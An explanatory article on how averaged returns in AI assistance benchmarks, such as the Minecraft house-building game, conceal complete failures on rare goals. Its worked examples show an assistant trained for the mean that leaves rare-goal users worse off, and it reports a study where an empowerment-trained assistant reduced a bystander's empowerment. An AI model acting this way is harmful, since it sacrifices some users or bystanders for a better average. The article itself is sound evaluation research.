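# How mean return hides rare severe failures and failed goals in assistance benchmarks

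## What an assistance benchmark measures and what its mean averages over

An assistance benchmark tests how well an AI agent helps someone whose goal the agent cannot observe. For example, a player in the video game Minecraft has to build a house and sees the plan as a translucent blueprint over the landscape. The agent builds alongside the player but cannot see the blueprint, so it has to work out the design from the blocks already in place and the player's actions. When the player marks the outline of a foundation, the agent can dig out the rest. If the agent has made the walls too high and the player knocks off one block, the agent can lower the rest of the walls to match.

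The agent in such a test is the *assistant* and the player is the *user*. The user is sometimes a real person but more often a *human model*, a program that stands in for a person so that the test can run thousands of times. The house is the *goal*, and one complete run of user and assistant on one goal is an *episode*. Evaluators score an assistant by averaging its results over many episodes, and they compare assistants largely by those averages.

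### The assistance game

The formal model behind these benchmarks is the assistance game, in which a user and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the user knows what earns it. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) sets out an early version called the hidden-goal Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which each action changes the state of the world and brings a reward. In the hidden-goal version, the user starts each episode by picking a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant observes everything except that goal. The paper also describes the game as a collection of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, with the assistant placed in one of them without being told which. An average score for the game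 is therefore an average over the whole collection.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the user as a second decision-maker, whereas Fern and colleagues had treated the user as part of the environment. A user modeled this way may give up some reward early on to teach the assistant.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use the following notation. The goal is a parameter $\theta$, which fixes the reward and which only the user observes. The user follows a policy $\pi_H$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state for a given $\theta$. The assistant follows a policy $\pi_R$ that depends on the history of states and actions so far, with $\theta$ left out. Their joint expected return is

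$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the user's and the assistant's actions, $R$ is their shared reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the *return* of one episode. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages the return over every random draw: the goal and starting state at the beginning, then the user's action, the assistant's action and the world's response at each step.

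Those draws fall into layers. Suppose users come in types $u$, such as slow or error-prone builders, and let $q(u\mid\theta)$ be the share of type $u$ among users with goal $\theta$. The same quantity is then

$$J=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\sum_{u}q(u\mid\theta)\,J_{\theta,u}$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability of the goal and $J_{\theta,u}$ is the expected return for that goal and that type of user. What remains inside $J_{\theta,u}$ is chance: the starting position, an unlucky move, a random choice by the assistant. A benchmark estimates $J$ by the *mean return*, the plain average over its test episodes, which adds up all three layers at once. The weights $p$ and $q$ come from whoever built the benchmark, and real users may have quite different ones.

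Averaging over goals is a choice, and Fern and colleagues already allowed an assistant to maximise either the expected or the worst-case total reward. Recent theoretical papers also differ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the expected discounted return, with a starting distribution over goals that both players know. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead fixes the sequence of goals before play begins and measures joint success by regret, a shortfall against better play.

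### The Minecraft benchmark

The house-building test is the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), which Laidlaw and colleagues built because earlier assistance games were so small. Most had around ten possible goals or fewer and took place in grid worlds, with tasks like collecting gemstones. With ten goals, a paper can report a result for each. MBAG has a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells and ten block types, including air, and its designers put the number of possible goals above $10^{400}$. The houses it uses come from an older dataset, CraftAssist, whose compilers asked people to build any house they liked. Training and test houses are separate, so the assistant is tested only on houses it did not see in training.

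The edit distance between the world and the plan is the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn one into the other. The reward is the decrease in this distance, so a correct action by either player gets +1 and an incorrect one gets −1. (The paper's formula subtracts the two distances in the opposite order, which would flip the signs, but the text makes the intended signs clear.) Without discounting, an episode's rewards add up to the edit distance at the start minus the edit distance at the end.

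Laidlaw and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes for each assistant. Their results tables report three averages instead of mean return: the percentage of the house standing at the end, the number of place and break actions the user took, and the percentage of the house the assistant built. The first is close to the return rescaled by the size of the house. Rescaling gives every house equal weight, whereas mean return gives larger houses more.

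| Human model | Assistant | Goal completed (%) | User's actions | Built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0 |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5 |
| piKL | none | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
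| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| piKL | SFT | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3 |

PPO is a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. AssistanceZero, the method Laidlaw and colleagues propose, learns to predict the goal and the user's next action and uses those predictions to plan. The pretrained assistant predicts what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do, and the SFT assistant is the same model fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human helper. The first of the two human models imitates recorded players. The second, piKL, adds a planning step that brings its building speed close to that of real people.

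Each cell in the table is a mean over houses and chance. There is almost no averaging over different users, because each half of the table uses only one program as the user. Both programs learned from 18 recorded episodes by five people. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a model with memory can capture differences in skill by implicitly mixing several kinds of player. If theirs does, the means also average over those kinds of player, which aren't labeled and so can't be separated.

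The paper never defines the ± in these tables. It probably measures how precisely the 1,000 episodes estimate the mean, in which case we can use it to calculate the spread between episodes. For AssistanceZero's 79.8% ± 0.9, the standard deviation from house to house would be about 28 percentage points (0.9 × √1,000) if 0.9 is a standard error, or about 15 if it is the half-width of a 95% interval. Under either reading, results vary widely between houses even though the mean is estimated precisely.

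The last row's error margins on the first two measures are about three times as wide as those in neighbouring rows. Running a tenth as many episodes would produce roughly that difference, but the paper reports 1,000 episodes for every row. The saving in user actions is large enough to remain clear despite the wider margins, but the gain in completion, from 90.0% to 92.6%, is much less certain.

### The unassisted baseline

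The rows without an assistant give the *unassisted baseline*, the result the same user gets on the same goals alone. The other rows are hard to interpret without it. The pretrained assistant's 89.8% completion is higher than the 79.8% that AssistanceZero reaches in the upper half of the table, but the piKL human model completes 90.0% by itself. One of the PPO variants in the paper's appendix ended with 62.4% of the house complete, while the same human model alone completes 70.8% with fewer actions. That assistant's share of the building was −14.4%, which means that on average it did more damage than useful work.

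Fern and colleagues noted that in the general game, an assistant's actions can leave the user worse off than having no assistant. They excluded this by assumption in a restricted version of the game, for which they could prove stronger results. A benchmark cannot make that assumption, so it needs a baseline without an assistant. But MBAG's tables compare two means. AssistanceZero's nine-point gain over the lone human model is an average of gains and losses on individual houses, and it could include many losses.

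Some newer tests build the baseline into the score. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures speedup, which is how much sooner the user finishes with help than without it. Its benchmark, which goes back to *NOPA* (2023), is a simulated household where a helper has to infer the chore and fetch or put away objects. A helper that guesses goals at random scores −2.2%, so on average it slows the user down, while the best version of MindZero scores 19.1%. The reported results average three runs of each episode to reduce variance. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but it can also hide one bad run among two ordinary ones.

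*InteractiveWorld* (2026) introduces InteractiveBench, which tests assistants that see what the user sees and give guidance. The simulated user is instructed to follow that guidance and not to act on intentions of its own. It passes every task with an oracle assistant and none without an assistant, so every success can be credited to the assistant. But no assistant can lower a baseline pass rate of zero, so the benchmark can't measure whether an assistant leaves the user worse off than working alone.

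### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their assistant with 16 people. Each participant received a different house from the test set and built it five times. After one practice build, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. People get faster at a house they have built before, so the researchers used a Latin square to make each condition come first, second, third and fourth equally often across participants. They did not tell participants which assistant they had.

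Participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 ± 0.4 on a five-point scale, the SFT assistant at 1.7 ± 0.3 and the human expert at 4.0 ± 0.5. Here the paper defines the margins as 90% confidence intervals. Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The researchers divided each person's action count by the same person's count when building alone, so each participant served as their own baseline, unlike in the simulation tables.

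A confidence interval describes how precisely the study estimates the average rating, and it can be narrow even if some participants were very unhappy. The paper's main figure on the study has one panel of means with 90% intervals and one of box plots, which show the median, quartiles, range and outliers. Only the box plots show how the worst-served participant fared. The simulation tables include nothing comparable, and neither does the paper's grid of tests with unfamiliar human models, which gives a mean for each pairing. Because no two participants built the same house, even the box plots can't show whether a bad result was due to the participant or the house.

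The MindZero study with real people was similar in size, with 12 participants doing household tasks. MindZero's mean speedup was 19.7%, with a standard error of 6.3 points. If that error was computed across the 12 participants, their individual speedups had a standard deviation of about 22 points, which is larger than the mean.

### Where the evaluator gets the goal

The evaluator picks the goal and so can compute a return that the assistant cannot. In MBAG, the test program randomly selects a goal house and gives it to the human model and the scoring code, but leaves it out of the assistant's observations. Participants in the human study did not choose their houses either.

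Tests of language-model assistants work the same way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of ambiguous questions, each with a list of things the asker might have meant. The benchmark treats one of these as the true intent and gives it to a language model that plays the user. The assistant may ask for clarification, and a second language model then grades its answer against the reference answer for the true intent. The assistant has to estimate its reward from guesses about what the user meant.

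Grading of this kind introduces errors that counting blocks does not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people check it, and the annotators agreed with the automatic judgement of answer quality in 41 of 57 cases and with the simulated user's decision to accept an answer in 72 of 89. Their second test, a household cooking benchmark called ADAPT, already averages within each episode, because the score is the share of the user's hidden preferences that the final result satisfies. Their assistant averages 56.0% on users unlike those in its examples. The error bars show the standard deviation between the means of four splits of the data, which gives little information about how much individual users differ.

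Outside the laboratory, the assistant isn't given $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people are prone to misstating their objectives, so asking them is not a reliable way to learn $\theta$. Zhang and colleagues call reliable labels of what real users want extremely difficult and costly to collect at scale. Often there isn't even a list of candidate goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) has a language model propose, revise and discard possible goals during a conversation, so there is no fixed $p(\theta)$ to average over.

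Evaluators then turn to what they can observe, such as ratings or how often users accept a suggestion. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) includes acceptance rate among its measures for a coding assistant, but notes that users sometimes accept a suggestion that looks good and introduces a bug. The benchmark can detect such bugs only because its problems come with tests that the finished program has to pass.

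## Why a high mean is compatible with complete failure for some goals

### The mean as a weighted sum

A *stratum* is a group of episodes that share a goal, a user or a user type. If we sort a benchmark's episodes into strata by goal, the earlier sum over goals and user types reduces to

$$\bar J=\sum_i w_i J_i$$

where $J_i$ is the mean return in stratum $i$ and $w_i$ is that stratum's share of the episodes. When a goal makes up 5% of episodes, a fall of 60 points on that goal lowers the overall mean by only 3 points.

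The same formula gives the worst result that a given mean allows. On a scale from 0 to 100, the other goals can score at most 100, so a goal with share $w$ can score zero whenever the mean is no higher than $100(1-w)$. With a mean of 82, a goal that makes up as much as 18% of the episodes can fail completely. In the Minecraft benchmark, AssistanceZero's mean completion of 92.6% over 1,000 episodes is arithmetically compatible with 74 houses at zero and the rest finished, although that almost certainly didn't happen, because the simulated user completes 90% of the average house alone.

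Suppose a test has two goals, and all users with the same goal get the same score:

| | Goal 1 (90% of episodes) | Goal 2 (10% of episodes) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Assistant A | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| Assistant B | 80 | 75 | 79.5 |

Assistant A has a higher mean return than Assistant B, even though B helps every user. A's mean is 22 points above the unassisted baseline, but A leaves every goal-2 user 50 points worse off than working alone.

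The ranking depends on how common goal 2 is. If goal 2 makes up a share $w$ of episodes, A's mean is $90-80w$ and B's is $80-5w$. The two are equal at $w=10/75$, so B ranks higher once goal 2 exceeds 13.3% of episodes. A's mean stays above the unassisted baseline until goal 2 reaches 37.5%.

The same problem occurs with classifiers. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) notes that average accuracy is more sensitive to errors in large groups than in small ones, and also reports a group-balanced average, which weights every group equally. With equal weights, A scores 50 and B scores 77.5.

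Rankings of real systems can change just as much. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) ranked search and recommendation systems twice, once by mean score and once by comparing their worst results first. One system fell from 6th place under the mean to 36th, and another rose from 31st to 9th. The evaluator faces the same choice of how to combine results from different requests, although none of these systems had to infer a hidden goal step by step.

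### Guessing the common goal

Training for the mean can produce an assistant like A. Suppose an assistant begins each episode knowing only that 95% of users have goal 1 and 5% have goal 2. It can guess the goal and act, or it can wait. A correct guess earns +1, waiting earns 0 and a wrong guess costs $c$. The expected return from guessing goal 1 is

$$0.95-0.05c$$

which is above zero whenever $c$ is below 19. In general, guessing the common goal beats waiting when $c$ is less than the odds in its favour. If goal 1 had a share of 99%, guessing would pay for any $c$ below 99.

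With $c=10$, always guessing goal 1 earns 950 points and loses 500 over 1,000 typical episodes, for a mean of 0.45. Each of the 50 goal-2 users loses 10 points. More training can't fix this, because always guessing goal 1 is the better policy under the objective. A partly trained assistant that still waits in some episodes would harm goal-2 users less.

Some assistants choose actions in a similar way. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) estimates the probability of each goal from the user's actions and instructions, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost. It updates its estimate at every step, so it can correct a wrong guess. But it plans with the $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ approximation, which scores each action as if all uncertainty about the goal will disappear right afterwards, so it assigns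 no value to an action whose only benefit is information about the goal.

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) simulates an ordinary statistical learning problem with a majority and a minority group. Of the methods compared, the one that minimized average loss during training had the best average performance but the highest loss on the minority group. Methods that put more weight on high-loss cases reduced the minority group's loss, with somewhat worse average performance.

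### Asking, waiting and hedging

The conflict can disappear if the assistant has another option. Suppose it can ask a question that costs $k$ and always reveals the goal. Every user then gets $1-k$, and asking beats guessing when

$$k<0.05(1+c)$$

The right-hand side is the probability of a wrong guess multiplied by the difference in return between a right guess and a wrong one. With $c=10$, asking is better whenever its penalty is below 0.55. An assistant trained to maximize mean return would then ask, and goal-2 users would do as well as everyone else.

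*Value of Information* (2026) gives a general version of this rule. The assistant calculates how much each possible question would raise the expected value of its next decision, and asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people make a similar trade-off, in which uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The conflict remains if the penalty for asking is large. With $c=1$ and $k=0.2$, the mean return is 0.9 for guessing and 0.8 for asking. Asking lowers the return by 0.2 in every episode, whereas guessing lowers it by 2, but only for the one user in twenty who has goal 2.

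The outcome therefore depends on the penalty for asking a question, which the evaluator often has to make up. In the ambiguous-question test by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, messages within a word budget carry no penalty. Beyond the budget, the penalty rises in proportion to the extra length, reaching 1 at twice the budget. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less attention for the others. The agent can keep working while it waits for an answer, which lowers the penalty. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that timing also matters. For example, a question about the shape of a house is less useful after the agent has built the wrong walls.

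Horvitz's 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, draws its examples from LookOut, a system for scheduling meetings. Mutlu explains in a lecture on the timing of help that Horvitz's analysis uses two threshold probabilities to separate acting, asking and doing nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold isn't always optimal. It also says that an answer has no positive information value if it leaves the assistant's beliefs, its permissions and the value of its actions unchanged.

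Waiting for evidence works like asking, but its drawback is delay. In the model of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the robot sees the user's action before choosing its own. The robot can then identify the user's goal if users with different goals make different first moves, but it learns nothing about the goal if all users start the same way.

Weak evidence for a rare goal may not be enough to stop the assistant from guessing the common one. Suppose the user's first move points to the right goal 90% of the time. If it points to goal 2, the probability of goal 2 rises from 5% to 32%, so goal 1 is still about twice as likely. Guessing goal 1 remains better than waiting if $c$ is below about 2.1.

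While it waits, the assistant can do things that are useful under several goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies how an assistant should act in a game before it learns the true reward. The household helper in *NOPA* estimates how likely each subgoal is to be needed across all the goals it considers possible, and it can put objects back when its guess changes. Users with rare goals may still get less help, since the subgoals that only they need have low probabilities, but reversible actions limit the damage from a wrong guess.

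### A theorem about average reward

Some assistants try to increase the user's *empowerment*, the influence of the user's actions on future states, instead of inferring a goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, whether or not it wants to leave.

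Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proved a link between empowerment and reward. They measure empowerment as

$$\mathcal E_\gamma=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(s^+;a_t^H\mid\tilde s_t)\right]$$

where $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state, $a_t^H$ is the user's current action and $\tilde s_t$ is the history so far. The mutual information $I$ is zero if the user's action makes no difference to the future, and it grows as different actions lead to more distinct futures.

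The other quantity in the theorem is the average-case reward, $\mathcal J_\gamma$. It is the user's expected discounted reward, averaged over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal R$. The user is Boltzmann-rational, so they are more likely to choose better actions but still make mistakes. A larger $\beta$ makes the user more consistent.

The proof relies on two assumptions about goals and states:

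- Skill coverage: the user's possible rewards are uniformly distributed, so no state is favoured in advance.
- Ergodicity: for some pair of user and assistant policies, the user has a positive chance of reaching every state from the start.

If both hold and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, then for any $\beta>0$

$$\sqrt{\mathcal E_\gamma}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal J_\gamma$$

where $e\approx2.718$. High empowerment therefore implies a minimum level of average-case reward, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead.

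$\mathcal J_\gamma$ is an average over goals, so the inequality gives no lower bound for a particular user's goal. Suppose that for two equally likely goals, an inequality of this kind guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Rewards of 0.4 and 0.4 satisfy it, and so do rewards of 0.8 and 0. With a uniform distribution over a continuous range of goals, as in the theorem, any single goal has zero weight and a small cluster of similar goals has very little.

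Myers and colleagues interpret $\mathcal R$ in three ways: uncertainty about one person's objective, a set of skills that the person may try, or a population of people with different objectives. Under the population reading, the bound does not guarantee a result for any individual. The average may not match a real population either, because actual goals are rarely uniformly distributed. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions require a correction term.

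It also gives an example in which empowerment conflicts with a person's goal. Having a child will leave a family with fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

### The case for maximising the mean

Expected-utility theory provides a good argument for using the mean anyway. Choosing an assistant is like choosing a lottery, because the goal, the user and chance determine the result. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences between lotteries:

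- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order. Independence has a natural meaning here. If two assistants do equally well on goal 1, their results on goal 2 should decide between them, however rare goal 2 is. (Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about how preferences change when the same event comes before two histories. With it, a sum of step-by-step rewards can represent the utility.)

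So if the goal frequencies are right and the rewards measure how good or bad each outcome is, maximising expected return is the right choice. A defender of the mean can accept that A treats goal-2 users badly and reply that the scoring was wrong. The theorem concerns utility, which doesn't have to match the benchmark's points. If an outcome scored 10 is a disaster, the evaluator should score it lower. With the other scores unchanged, B has the higher mean once that score drops below −15.

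### Unknown or shifting frequencies

Uncertainty about goal frequencies doesn't by itself defeat this argument. If goal 2's share is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, its expected share is 12.5%, and A still has the higher expected score. The mean score is linear in the shares, so an evaluator who cares only about expected utility can use the expected share and ignore the spread around it.

However, the evaluator needs a well-founded estimate of how common each goal is. If 10 of 100 randomly sampled users have goal 2, an approximate 95% interval for its share is 4% to 16%, which includes the share at which the ranking reverses. If a benchmark's designers chose the goals, a larger sample from the same benchmark gives no information about how common those goals are among real users.

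Goal frequencies can also change after training. With $c=10$, guessing goal 1 is better than waiting when goal 2 occurs 5% of the time. If goal 2 occurs 10% of the time, the expected return is $0.9-0.1\times10=-0.1$, so the same assistant does worse than one that always waits.

Anyone who has the mean for each stratum can recalculate the overall mean for new stratum frequencies, provided performance within each stratum stays the same. The overall mean alone is not enough for this calculation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes this kind of calculation, averaging the same conditional results over a chosen reference distribution.

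### Costs missing from the reward

The penalties in a reward function are often wrong, sometimes by a lot. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, tested published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that sets out and either arrives or crashes halfway. They then used the same method as the guess-or-wait calculation to find the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward.

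Of the nine reward functions that could be analysed this way, seven ranked a certain crash above staying parked. Even under the strictest, a car's driving would count as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but they do apply to the other eight. An agent could therefore maximise its expected reward perfectly and still drive terribly.

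The Minecraft benchmark has a milder version of the problem. Its reward gives right and wrong blocks equal weight, so on any single step, placing a block has a higher expected reward than doing nothing whenever the block is more likely to be right than wrong. If the user removes a wrong block, the reward for removal restores the lost point. Apart from any delay, the user's extra work and annoyance don't lower the reward.

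A reward can also omit effects on people other than the user. Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes in a grid world. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then measured the bystander's empowerment and compared it with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so the environments alone don't explain it.

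Expected utility can account for a harm that the reward leaves out if the evaluator can give that harm a finite penalty. People accept some risk of a crash when they drive, for example. But penalties can't express every rule an evaluator may want. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected reward while keeping another above a fixed floor can violate independence and continuity, two axioms of expected utility. When that happens, no single utility function represents the evaluator's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about goals with values that people can't compare or measure on one scale.

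### Gains to one user and losses to another

In the mean, 10 points gained by one user offset 10 points lost by another. This is reasonable when the same person has both the gains and the losses. Someone who uses A every day and has goal 2 on one day in ten averages 82 instead of 60. But if some people always have goal 2, they get 10 every time, and other users' higher scores don't help them.

Diaz argues that evaluators who rank systems by their mean adopt a utilitarian position, often without saying so. He contrasts this with John Rawls's difference principle, under which someone who doesn't know which result they will get should choose the option with the best worst case. For three users, results of 1, 0 and 0 have a higher mean than 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, but the difference principle favours the second set. If the numbers are utilities, someone who maximises expected utility and has an equal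 chance of being each user would choose the first. Diaz recommends using worst-case evaluation alongside the mean.

*Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) rejects this kind of addition more fundamentally. It draws on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard to argue that things are good *for* someone, so the sum of what is good for two people may not be good for anybody.

One alternative is to require that help never makes a user worse off. *Planning for Proactive Assistance in Environments with Partial Observability* (2021) sets a similar condition for a given goal, requiring the user's cost with the assistant to be lower than their minimum cost alone. A fails this condition for goal 2. But the condition can rule out a lot of useful help if it is applied to every possible goal. In the guess-or-wait example, it would forbid guessing goal 1 even if only one user in a million had goal 2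 and a wrong guess barely raised that user's cost.

Evaluators could instead add up only the harms, measured from a default such as the unassisted baseline. A then causes an average of 5 points of harm per episode (10% of 50) and B causes none. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) finds that sensible defaults avoid some objectionable results of maximising expected utility, such as kidnapping one person to save five hospital patients. But if harms are simply added, enough moderate headaches still outweigh a premature death.

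Even someone who thinks average welfare is what counts may not be able to measure it by averaging user ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that is often used to justify adding people's utilities together. The paper argues that the theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, and that the preferences developers collect from users can be quite different. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), some people disliked AI systems that imitate humans, an objection that majority preferences can outweigh.

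The expected-utility argument correctly favours A for every user if each user has goal 2 one time in ten, the scores include all the important costs, and a score of 10 does not understate how bad the outcome is. If goal 2 instead belongs to a separate group of people, choosing A also requires a moral judgement that the other users' gains justify this group's losses.

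## Results broken down by goal

A low mean return on one goal can have three causes:

- The goal is hard, so that users do badly on it alone and even a perfect assistant could add little.
- The assistant infers the goal late or wrongly, although it is one of the goals the assistant considers.
- The goal lies outside the set that the assistant considers, so no amount of evidence can lead to the right guess.

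The unassisted baseline for the same goal helps to tell these apart. So does *regret*, the gap between the best return achievable on that goal and the return obtained. Evaluators can estimate the best return by running an assistant that knows the goal from the start. With invented scores out of 100, the patterns look like this:

| Cause of the result | User alone | With assistant | Assistant told the goal | Gain over baseline | Regret |
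|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | 20 | 24 | 26 | +4 | 2 |
| Late inference | 50 | 60 | 90 | +10 | 30 |
| Wrong inference or missing goal | 60 | 25 | 90 | −35 | 65 |

The top and bottom rows have almost the same score with the assistant, but better goal inference would add only 2 points in the top row, compared with 65 in the bottom row. Goal 2 in the two-assistant example, where help lowered users' scores from 60 points to 10, resembles the bottom row.

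The evaluator can't tell from these figures whether the assistant guessed the wrong goal or didn't have the right one in its set. To find out, the evaluator can add the goal to the set and rerun the same episodes. If the evaluator estimates the best possible return by giving the goal to the assistant under test, and that assistant carries it out poorly, the estimate will be too low and the goal will look harder than it is.

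Some regret is unavoidable, because the assistant starts without knowing the goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, give a formula for it. In shared autonomy, a user and a program steer the same robot. Let $x$ be the program's share of control and $V_g(x)$ the value of that share when the goal is $g$. The best share for goal $g$ is $x_g$, and the best compromise under the program's current beliefs is $\bar x$. If the program gives goal $g$ a probability of $b(g)$, then

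$$\sum_g b(g)\,\bigl(V_g(x_g)-V_g(\bar x)\bigr)=\frac12\sum_g b(g)\,|V_g''(z_g)|\,(x_g-\bar x)^2$$

where $z_g$ lies between $x_g$ and $\bar x$. The paper presents this as the advantage of its method over acting on the single likeliest goal. But the left-hand side compares the compromise with perfect knowledge of the goal, so it measures the regret that remains even under the best compromise.

The regret from compromising between goals falls mostly on rare goals. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the best share, which is 0.2 for goal 1 and 0.8 for goal 2. If goal 1 has a probability of 90%, the best compromise is 0.26. Regret is then 0.0036 for goal 1 and about 0.29 for goal 2, which is 81 times as much.

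### Right and wrong predictions

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) varied task difficulty separately from whether the robot's prediction was correct. Eight students used their own arm movements to steer a robot towards the farther of two objects on a table. The researchers made the grasp easy or hard by moving the target. When the prediction was right, the robot headed for the target. When it was wrong, the robot headed for whichever object was closer, which at first was the wrong one.

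Each student did all four tasks with two styles of help. Timid help increased with the robot's confidence up to a ceiling and never took control away from the user. Aggressive help took over once confidence passed a threshold. The robot's confidence depended only on how close it was to the object it had predicted, so it could be very confident in a wrong prediction.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and aggressive help was 19.4 seconds slower than timid help overall. But when the prediction was right, aggressive help was faster for all eight students on the hard task and took about the same time as timid help on the easy task. If the two styles were equally fast on the hard task, a result that one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. Aggressive help must therefore have added roughly 39 seconds or more to the average task with a wrong prediction to produce the overall 19.4-second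 difference.

The overall figure also gives the four tasks equal weight, as if the robot guessed wrong half the time. The ranking could easily reverse if the robot guessed right 95% of the time. Dragan and Srinivasa discuss two earlier studies, one that found aggressive help better and one that found users preferred manual control, and attribute the disagreement to harder tasks in one of them.

### Small, large and incomplete goal sets

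The size and accuracy of the goal set matter too. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person trapped by heavy blocks in a grid world and an assistant that could move the blocks but couldn't see which space the person wanted to reach. The researchers compared assistants that infer the goal with one that increases the person's empowerment and so needs no goal set. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps.

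| Assistant | Success from corner (%) | Mean steps | Success from centre (%) | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, including the true one | 100 | 4.35 | 100 | 2.57 |
| Two candidate goals, true one missing | 92 | 4.51 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Every space a candidate goal | 90 | 4.35 | 50 | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100 | 5.24 | 100 | 4.8 |
| Told the goal | 100 | 4.1 | 100 | 1.91 |

In the centre scenario, a missing goal and an oversized goal set produce almost the same success rate. Only the comparison with a small, correct set shows that they are different problems. Both lead to the same kind of failure, in which the assistant puts a block on the true goal. The person then stops moving and waits beside it, so the assistant gets no new evidence and the two are stuck.

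The mean number of steps hides these failures because it counts only successful trials. From the centre, the assistant that considers every space averages 2.27 steps, and only the assistant told the goal is faster. If each failure counts as 1,000 steps, the average for the assistant that considers every space rises to about 501, compared with 4.8 for the empowerment assistant.

The table has no unassisted baseline. A person with a heavy block on every side presumably can't get out alone, so even 50% success is better than no help. The large regret therefore reflects missed opportunities to help. In shared control of a robot arm, where users can often finish the task themselves, the same kind of mistake can leave them worse off than with no help.

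### Goals outside the assistant's set

An assistant can become certain of a wrong goal because of the way it calculates probabilities. Given the user's movements $\xi$ and a set of known goals $\Theta$, a common rule with equal prior probabilities is

$$P(\theta\mid\xi)=\frac{P(\xi\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'\in\Theta}P(\xi\mid\theta')}$$

The probabilities of the known goals have to add up to 1. Suppose the user is heading for a goal that isn't one of them, and the movements have a likelihood of 0.001 under one known goal and 0.00001 under the other. Both explain the movements badly, but the rule gives the first goal a probability of 99%.

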